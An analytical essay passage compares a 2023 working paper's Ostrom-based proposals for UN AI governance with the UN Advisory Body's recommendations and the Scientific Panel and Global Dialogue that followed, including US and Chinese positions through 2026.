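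The seventh step departs furthest from Ostrom. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on her 1990 book, states the original principle that outside governments do not challenge users' right to devise their own institutions. In the working paper this becomes "legitimacy", meaning that governing bodies need the support of key actors, including AI companies. Hausenloy and Dennis thus reverse the principle, since they want users to recognise the authorities, whereas Ostrom wanted the authorities to recognise the users' rules. Earthbound Report's popular summary may explain the change, because it describes the principle as a need for higher authorities to accept a community's rules as "legitimate".

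Applied literally, the original principle would favour letting AI companies regulate themselves, which Hausenloy and Dennis reject. Stern gives them some support, since he thought local autonomy could be counterproductive in a global commons if users could push their costs onto outsiders, and might need some limits. So the change is defensible, but Ostrom's research on self-governing communities is not evidence for it. The resulting function is to bring companies, regulators and the public together in open forums, with guidelines to stop companies from capturing the process.

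Ostrom's last principle is that larger systems need nested layers of organisation. Hausenloy and Dennis propose that the Advisory Body test governance models with regions or small groups of countries before spreading the successful ones, and support governments willing to lead by example. The eighth function is to help low- and middle-income countries take part in these processes and share in the benefits. An international training system for government officials could be a first step.

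### Three versions of the list

The executive summary, main text and closing table each give a different version of the eight functions. The versions differ most on functions three to six.

| Step | Executive summary | Main text | Closing table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Worldwide consultations; calls to halt dangerous research | US and China first; worldwide consultations; halt to open release of frontier models | Participation of the US and China |
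| 4 | International scrutiny of companies' safety plans | Coherent monitoring and ISO standards | Data sharing for monitoring |
| 5 | Advice on regulation, especially for countries with little capacity | Guidelines for national sanctions | Support for binding regional and national law |
| 6 | Safe spaces where developers and regulators share knowledge | Mediation of disputes | Mediation to build trust between developers and regulators |

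Some of these differences are only in emphasis, but others would change what the UN did. The summary and the closing table leave out Hausenloy and Dennis's proposals to stop the open release of frontier models and to have the UN draft guidelines for sanctions. The main text is the best guide to what they proposed because it is the only version that gives reasons.

### Binding oversight from a body that cannot bind

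Hausenloy and Dennis write in the first part of the paper that "only binding oversight can coordinate responsible progress" in AI, but the eight functions they propose for the UN in the third part are all non-binding. They explain that states would make binding law while the UN did the preparatory work. They expect binding international governance to take years of building capacity and trust, and think it might eventually lead to a framework with strict safety requirements and audits, signed by all 193 member states.

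This is coherent as long as states do their part, above all the United States and China. If they don't, only the UN's norms remain, and by the paper's own argument these are not enough. Norm-building also gives regulators more time only if developers slow down, and the paper offers little to make them do so beyond public pressure and the hope of national law.

Ostrom's research suggests that the premise is too strong, which helps the paper's case for norms. In laboratory experiments she describes, groups of eight people decided how much to take from a shared fund. When they could not communicate, they overused it even more than theory predicted. When they could talk face to face, their joint earnings rose considerably, even though nobody enforced their promises. When they could fine one another without talking first, their net earnings fell because they spent too much on punishment. Groups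 that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching about 90 percent of the possible maximum.

A field experiment in Colombia also supports the worry about regulating too early. Villagers who had to follow an outside rule, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had no rule but could talk to one another. Weak outside enforcement can evidently be worse than none. But the groups were small, played for small sums, and bore the costs of overuse themselves. Ostrom and colleagues also found that norms alone are not always enough, and that someone then has to make rules, monitor compliance and punish violations.

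### From villages to the world

Most of Ostrom's cases were local, with users who shared a culture and an interest in sustaining the resource. Stern notes that global commons, by contrast, can have billions of users from very different societies, that the harm often falls on other people or later generations, and that learning from mistakes is much harder. Frontier AI is unusual because it resembles a local commons in one respect: in 2023, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced systems. On the other points, it looks much more like climate change.

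Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why global commons would be especially difficult to manage, and at least three apply strongly to AI. Treaties need each country's consent, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Rapid change makes past lessons less useful. And there is only one globe to experiment with, which weakens the idea of trying out rules in a few countries first. Local experiments can show which safety tests are practical, but if one country's lax rules led to a catastrophe, the others might not get the chance to learn from it.

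Ostrom and her co-authors still saw the local lessons as starting points. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, by McGinnis and Ostrom, goes further and argues that the underlying logic is similar at the local and global scales. Stern's conclusion falls between these views. He thought most of the principles carried over but needed rewording and some additions. Two of his additions were to invest in science and to combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, because people cannot judge the state of a complex global system just by looking at it.

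Hausenloy and Dennis would have benefited from those two. Ostrom's original list has no separate principle on science, perhaps because herders and fishers can learn much about their resource from using it. Hausenloy and Dennis followed that list so closely that they left no obvious place for the IPCC-style panel they had favoured.

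## October 2023 to December 2026: what the Advisory Body recommended and what governments set up

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held its first meeting online on 27 October 2023, about a month after the working paper came out. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, co-chaired it. Other members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in July. Hausenloy and Dennis had worried that a panel of experts from AI companies might not take a call for a temporary stop seriously. People from AI companies were a minority of the Advisory Body's members.

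Guterres's terms of reference gave the Advisory Body a year. A first report would set out options by the end of 2023, and a second could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency. But the terms also required the members to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which made it awkward to recommend an agency with power over companies.

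### Seven functions, then seven recommendations

In its interim report of 21 December 2023, the Advisory Body listed seven functions for an international institution, or a network of them:

1. Regularly assess where AI is heading and what it implies.
2. Make the various governance efforts compatible, through a global framework endorsed at the UN.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
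4. Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote cooperation on talent, computing power and data.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Secure compliance and accountability, based on agreed norms.

The last two would need the most authority. After consulting on the list, the Advisory Body concluded that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to carry them out. Its final report, which the United Nations (2024) released on 19 September, therefore concentrates on the less demanding functions. It has seven recommendations:

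1. A **scientific panel** of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, plus shorter reports when new risks emerged.
2. A **policy dialogue** would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare their rules and, if they wished, share information about serious AI incidents.
3. A **standards exchange** would keep a register of definitions and technical standards. The main standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but had no agreed definitions of words like "safety" and "fairness".
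4. A **capacity development network** would train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data.
5. A **global fund** would help pay for this. The Advisory Body cited estimates of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies.
6. A **data framework** would set out principles and model contracts for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. An **AI office** in the UN Secretariat would support the rest and advise the Secretary-General.

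The main argument for working through the UN was that other forums left most countries out. The Advisory Body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the British and South Korean AI summits. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African Group.

### How the recommendations compare with the working paper

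| Function in the working paper | Closest proposal from the Advisory Body | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Focus on extreme risks and human control, from the research stage | Scientific panel | Covers all of AI, including its benefits |
| 2. Spread good practice until countries converge | Policy dialogue and standards exchange | Little difference |
| 3. Start with the US and China, consult worldwide, halt open release of frontier models | Policy dialogue open to all states | No priority for the two countries and no halt |
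| 4. Support coherent monitoring and ISO standards | Standards exchange and voluntary incident sharing | No monitoring of laboratories or hardware |
| 5. Write guidelines for national sanctions | None | Enforcement appears only as a task for a possible future agency |
| 6. Mediate disputes | None | No proposal for settling disputes |
| 7. Hold open forums with companies and the public | Policy dialogue | No separate guidelines against capture by companies |
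| 8. Help poorer countries take part and benefit | Capacity network, global fund and data framework | Much more detailed, and includes access to computing power |

The working paper and the Advisory Body's recommendations overlap most on the UN's general role, which is to convene, inform and help countries that lack expertise. The Advisory Body also supplied a design for a panel like the IPCC, which the working paper had promised but left out. It suggested how to nominate members, how often they should report and who would support them, and it wanted them to reach their conclusions independently.

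The final report comes closest to addressing sanctions in a passage about lessons from older institutions. One of them is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The task force is arguably a better precedent for the working paper's scheme of coordinated national penalties than any of the four institutions that Hausenloy and Dennis reviewed, but the Advisory Body did not base a recommendation on it.

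There is also no counterpart to mediation. Both texts mention the UN Commission on International Trade Law. Hausenloy and Dennis admired its arbitration rules, while the Advisory Body thought the Commission could start work on the data framework.

The two differ more sharply over open release. The Advisory Body favoured what it called "meaningful openness", in which developers disclose enough about a model and its training data for outsiders to examine it. It suggested only that a workshop might consider the limits, "if any", of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI. Its global fund would also help developers in poorer countries adapt existing open models. This is not quite the reverse of the working paper's position, because the fund was meant for small and medium-sized models, while Hausenloy and Dennis objected to wider access at the frontier and also wanted poorer countries to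 have useful applications. The main difference is that Hausenloy and Dennis thought developers should not keep releasing frontier models while the world works out its rules, whereas the Advisory Body left that question open.

The final report does not single out frontier research either. It focuses on near-term risks and opportunities, although it suggests risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an early topic for the policy dialogue. In May 2024 the Advisory Body had surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries. Seventy-eight percent were concerned or very concerned about damage to information integrity, and 75 percent about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were that concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category that included loss of human control. But the survey covered only the next 18 months, so it is weak evidence against the working paper's priorities,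 which were based on where AI might be heading in the longer term.

The worldwide consultations more or less took place. The Advisory Body listed 47 events and meetings between January and May 2024, covering all four regions on Hausenloy and Dennis's proposed tour, though unevenly, with 15 entries under Europe and two under Africa. The published feedback is mostly about principles and institutions. Hausenloy and Dennis had wanted people to say what risks and pace of development they would accept, a harder question that the Advisory Body did not try to settle.

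None of this shows that the working paper influenced the Advisory Body. The final report's footnotes do not cite it, and neither author is listed as a member. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, so some members may have read the paper. But the shared ideas were common in 2023, and Guterres had named the IPCC as a possible model before the paper came out. The proposals more distinctive to Hausenloy and Dennis, such as sanction guidelines, mediation and a halt to open release, have no counterpart.

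### "An international AI agency?"

The final report discusses whether to create an agency but does not recommend one. The Advisory Body thought there was not yet a case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and found little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation. It also doubted the comparison with the IAEA. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and facilities, many of them under government control, whereas AI has a very wide range of uses and its strongest capabilities are spread across companies and states.

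The Advisory Body said, however, that governments might need an agency if uncontrollable AI systems became a real prospect, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence. The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and monitor systems that might threaten international peace.

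Hausenloy and Dennis had also put norms before binding powers, but mainly for technical reasons, whereas the Advisory Body gave more weight to political demand. Hausenloy and Dennis were stricter about the period before binding powers were in place, when they wanted companies to hold back from developing frontier models.

The Advisory Body admitted that AI develops so fast that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed that the scientific panel and the policy dialogue watch for threats. That seems a little weak, because none of the conditions has a measurable threshold, nobody has the job of declaring that AI has met one, and governments would then still have to negotiate the agency's founding treaty.

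### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Days before the Summit of the Future, the UN hoped member states would approve a new role for it in AI governance, as Ermert reported in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*. Hausenloy and Dennis had suggested that the summit could produce a Universal Declaration on AI. Instead, on 22 September 2024, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. It is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and AI is only one of its subjects.

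In the Compact, states committed themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding to build AI capacity, a step well short of creating the global fund. According to the OECD (2025), the Advisory Body's seven recommendations gave member states inspiration for the Compact. This is plausible, but the final report came out only three days before the summit, so most of the influence must have come through the interim report and the Advisory Body's briefings to governments.

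The General Assembly took almost another year to agree on the details. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Neither covers military uses of AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. They may review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they publish a yearly summary that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Governments do not have to approve the text, which should spare the Scientific Panel some of the delay and dilution that Hausenloy and Dennis feared from an IPCC for AI. But the panel cannot inspect a laboratory or make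 a company hand over information, so it can use companies' private evidence only if they choose to share it.

Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, whom Hausenloy and Dennis thanked in their acknowledgements, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they produced a preliminary report that July. This is fast by UN standards, as the IPCC usually takes years to complete a full assessment.

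The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year, but governments settled on one. At each meeting, governments and other participants can compare policies and discuss the Scientific Panel's findings. The co-chairs then write a summary, which can record disagreements but does not commit anyone to resolving them.

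The Secretariat also now has an office similar to the proposed AI office. In January 2025 the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI.

### What the new bodies add, and what they lack

The clearest advantage of a permanent UN meeting is universal membership, since attendance doesn't depend on a host's guest list. The Advisory Body pointed out that participation in the AI summits had been inconsistent even among attending countries. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the British summit in 2023, but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later. A permanent meeting also gives officials from countries with no AI industry a regular chance to question officials from countries that have one.

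Shared evidence is useful too, though the Scientific Panel is not the only source of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, already reviews the risks of the most capable systems. The Scientific Panel covers a wider range of subjects, and governments that had no part in commissioning the other report may find it easier to accept findings from experts they appointed. But if the two reports mostly repeat each other, the UN will have used scarce experts to gain legitimacy rather than knowledge, a problem Hausenloy and Dennis raised in 2023. The duplication may still be worthwhile, because a finding that Brazil, China and Nigeria all accept can be more useful in a negotiation than a better one that they don't.

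The weaknesses follow from the two bodies' limited powers. They have no say over what companies build, and a yearly report and a two-day meeting are a slow way to follow a field that changes month by month. Their agenda is also much broader than the working paper's. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), the NYU Center on International Cooperation's advice to the organisers, identified three main problems caused by fragmented AI governance: unequal benefits, the question of who controls the infrastructure behind AI, and incompatible national rules. These are reasonable priorities for a meeting of all UN members, but they do not include loss of control over frontier systems, the first concern for Hausenloy and Dennis.

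Governments never gave the bodies the job of regulating, so it is fairer to judge them by whether they change what governments and companies regard as acceptable. One Global Dialogue and one preliminary report are too little evidence to judge that. There is more evidence on whether the most important governments want the UN to have even this role.

### The United States and China

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems, which passed by consensus in March 2024. In July China led another, on building capacity in developing countries.

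The American position then changed with the administration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The American representative called the panel, which can only publish reports, an overreach of the UN's mandate.

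China has been more supportive, although it doesn't rely on the UN alone. In July 2025 it proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai.

The February vote is evidence both for and against the working paper. Hausenloy and Dennis thought that countries with no stake in the leading AI companies could put pressure on those that had one. Nearly all the states that voted opposed the American position, but they did not change it. The United States could not stop the Scientific Panel, however, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. An agency that needed American ratification would probably not exist. A body that only gives advice may be the most the UN can have without American support.

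Hausenloy and Dennis also advised starting with the United States and China, and later events partly support that advice. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

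The two governments that matter most did hold talks with each other, but outside the UN, on subjects close to the working paper's main concerns. Hausenloy and Dennis had wanted the Advisory Body to press for cooperation between the two countries and help build it, but there is no sign that the UN brokered these talks. The incident channel resembles something the Advisory Body had wanted for its policy dialogue, where every member state could have learned from the reports.

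The arrangement makes some sense because two rivals can probably speak more frankly about accidents and military systems in private than in front of 191 other governments, and the Global Dialogue does not cover military AI anyway. But other countries have no part in the talks, even though they would share the consequences if a frontier system caused serious harm. They also cannot check what the two sides have agreed, since so little of it is in writing.
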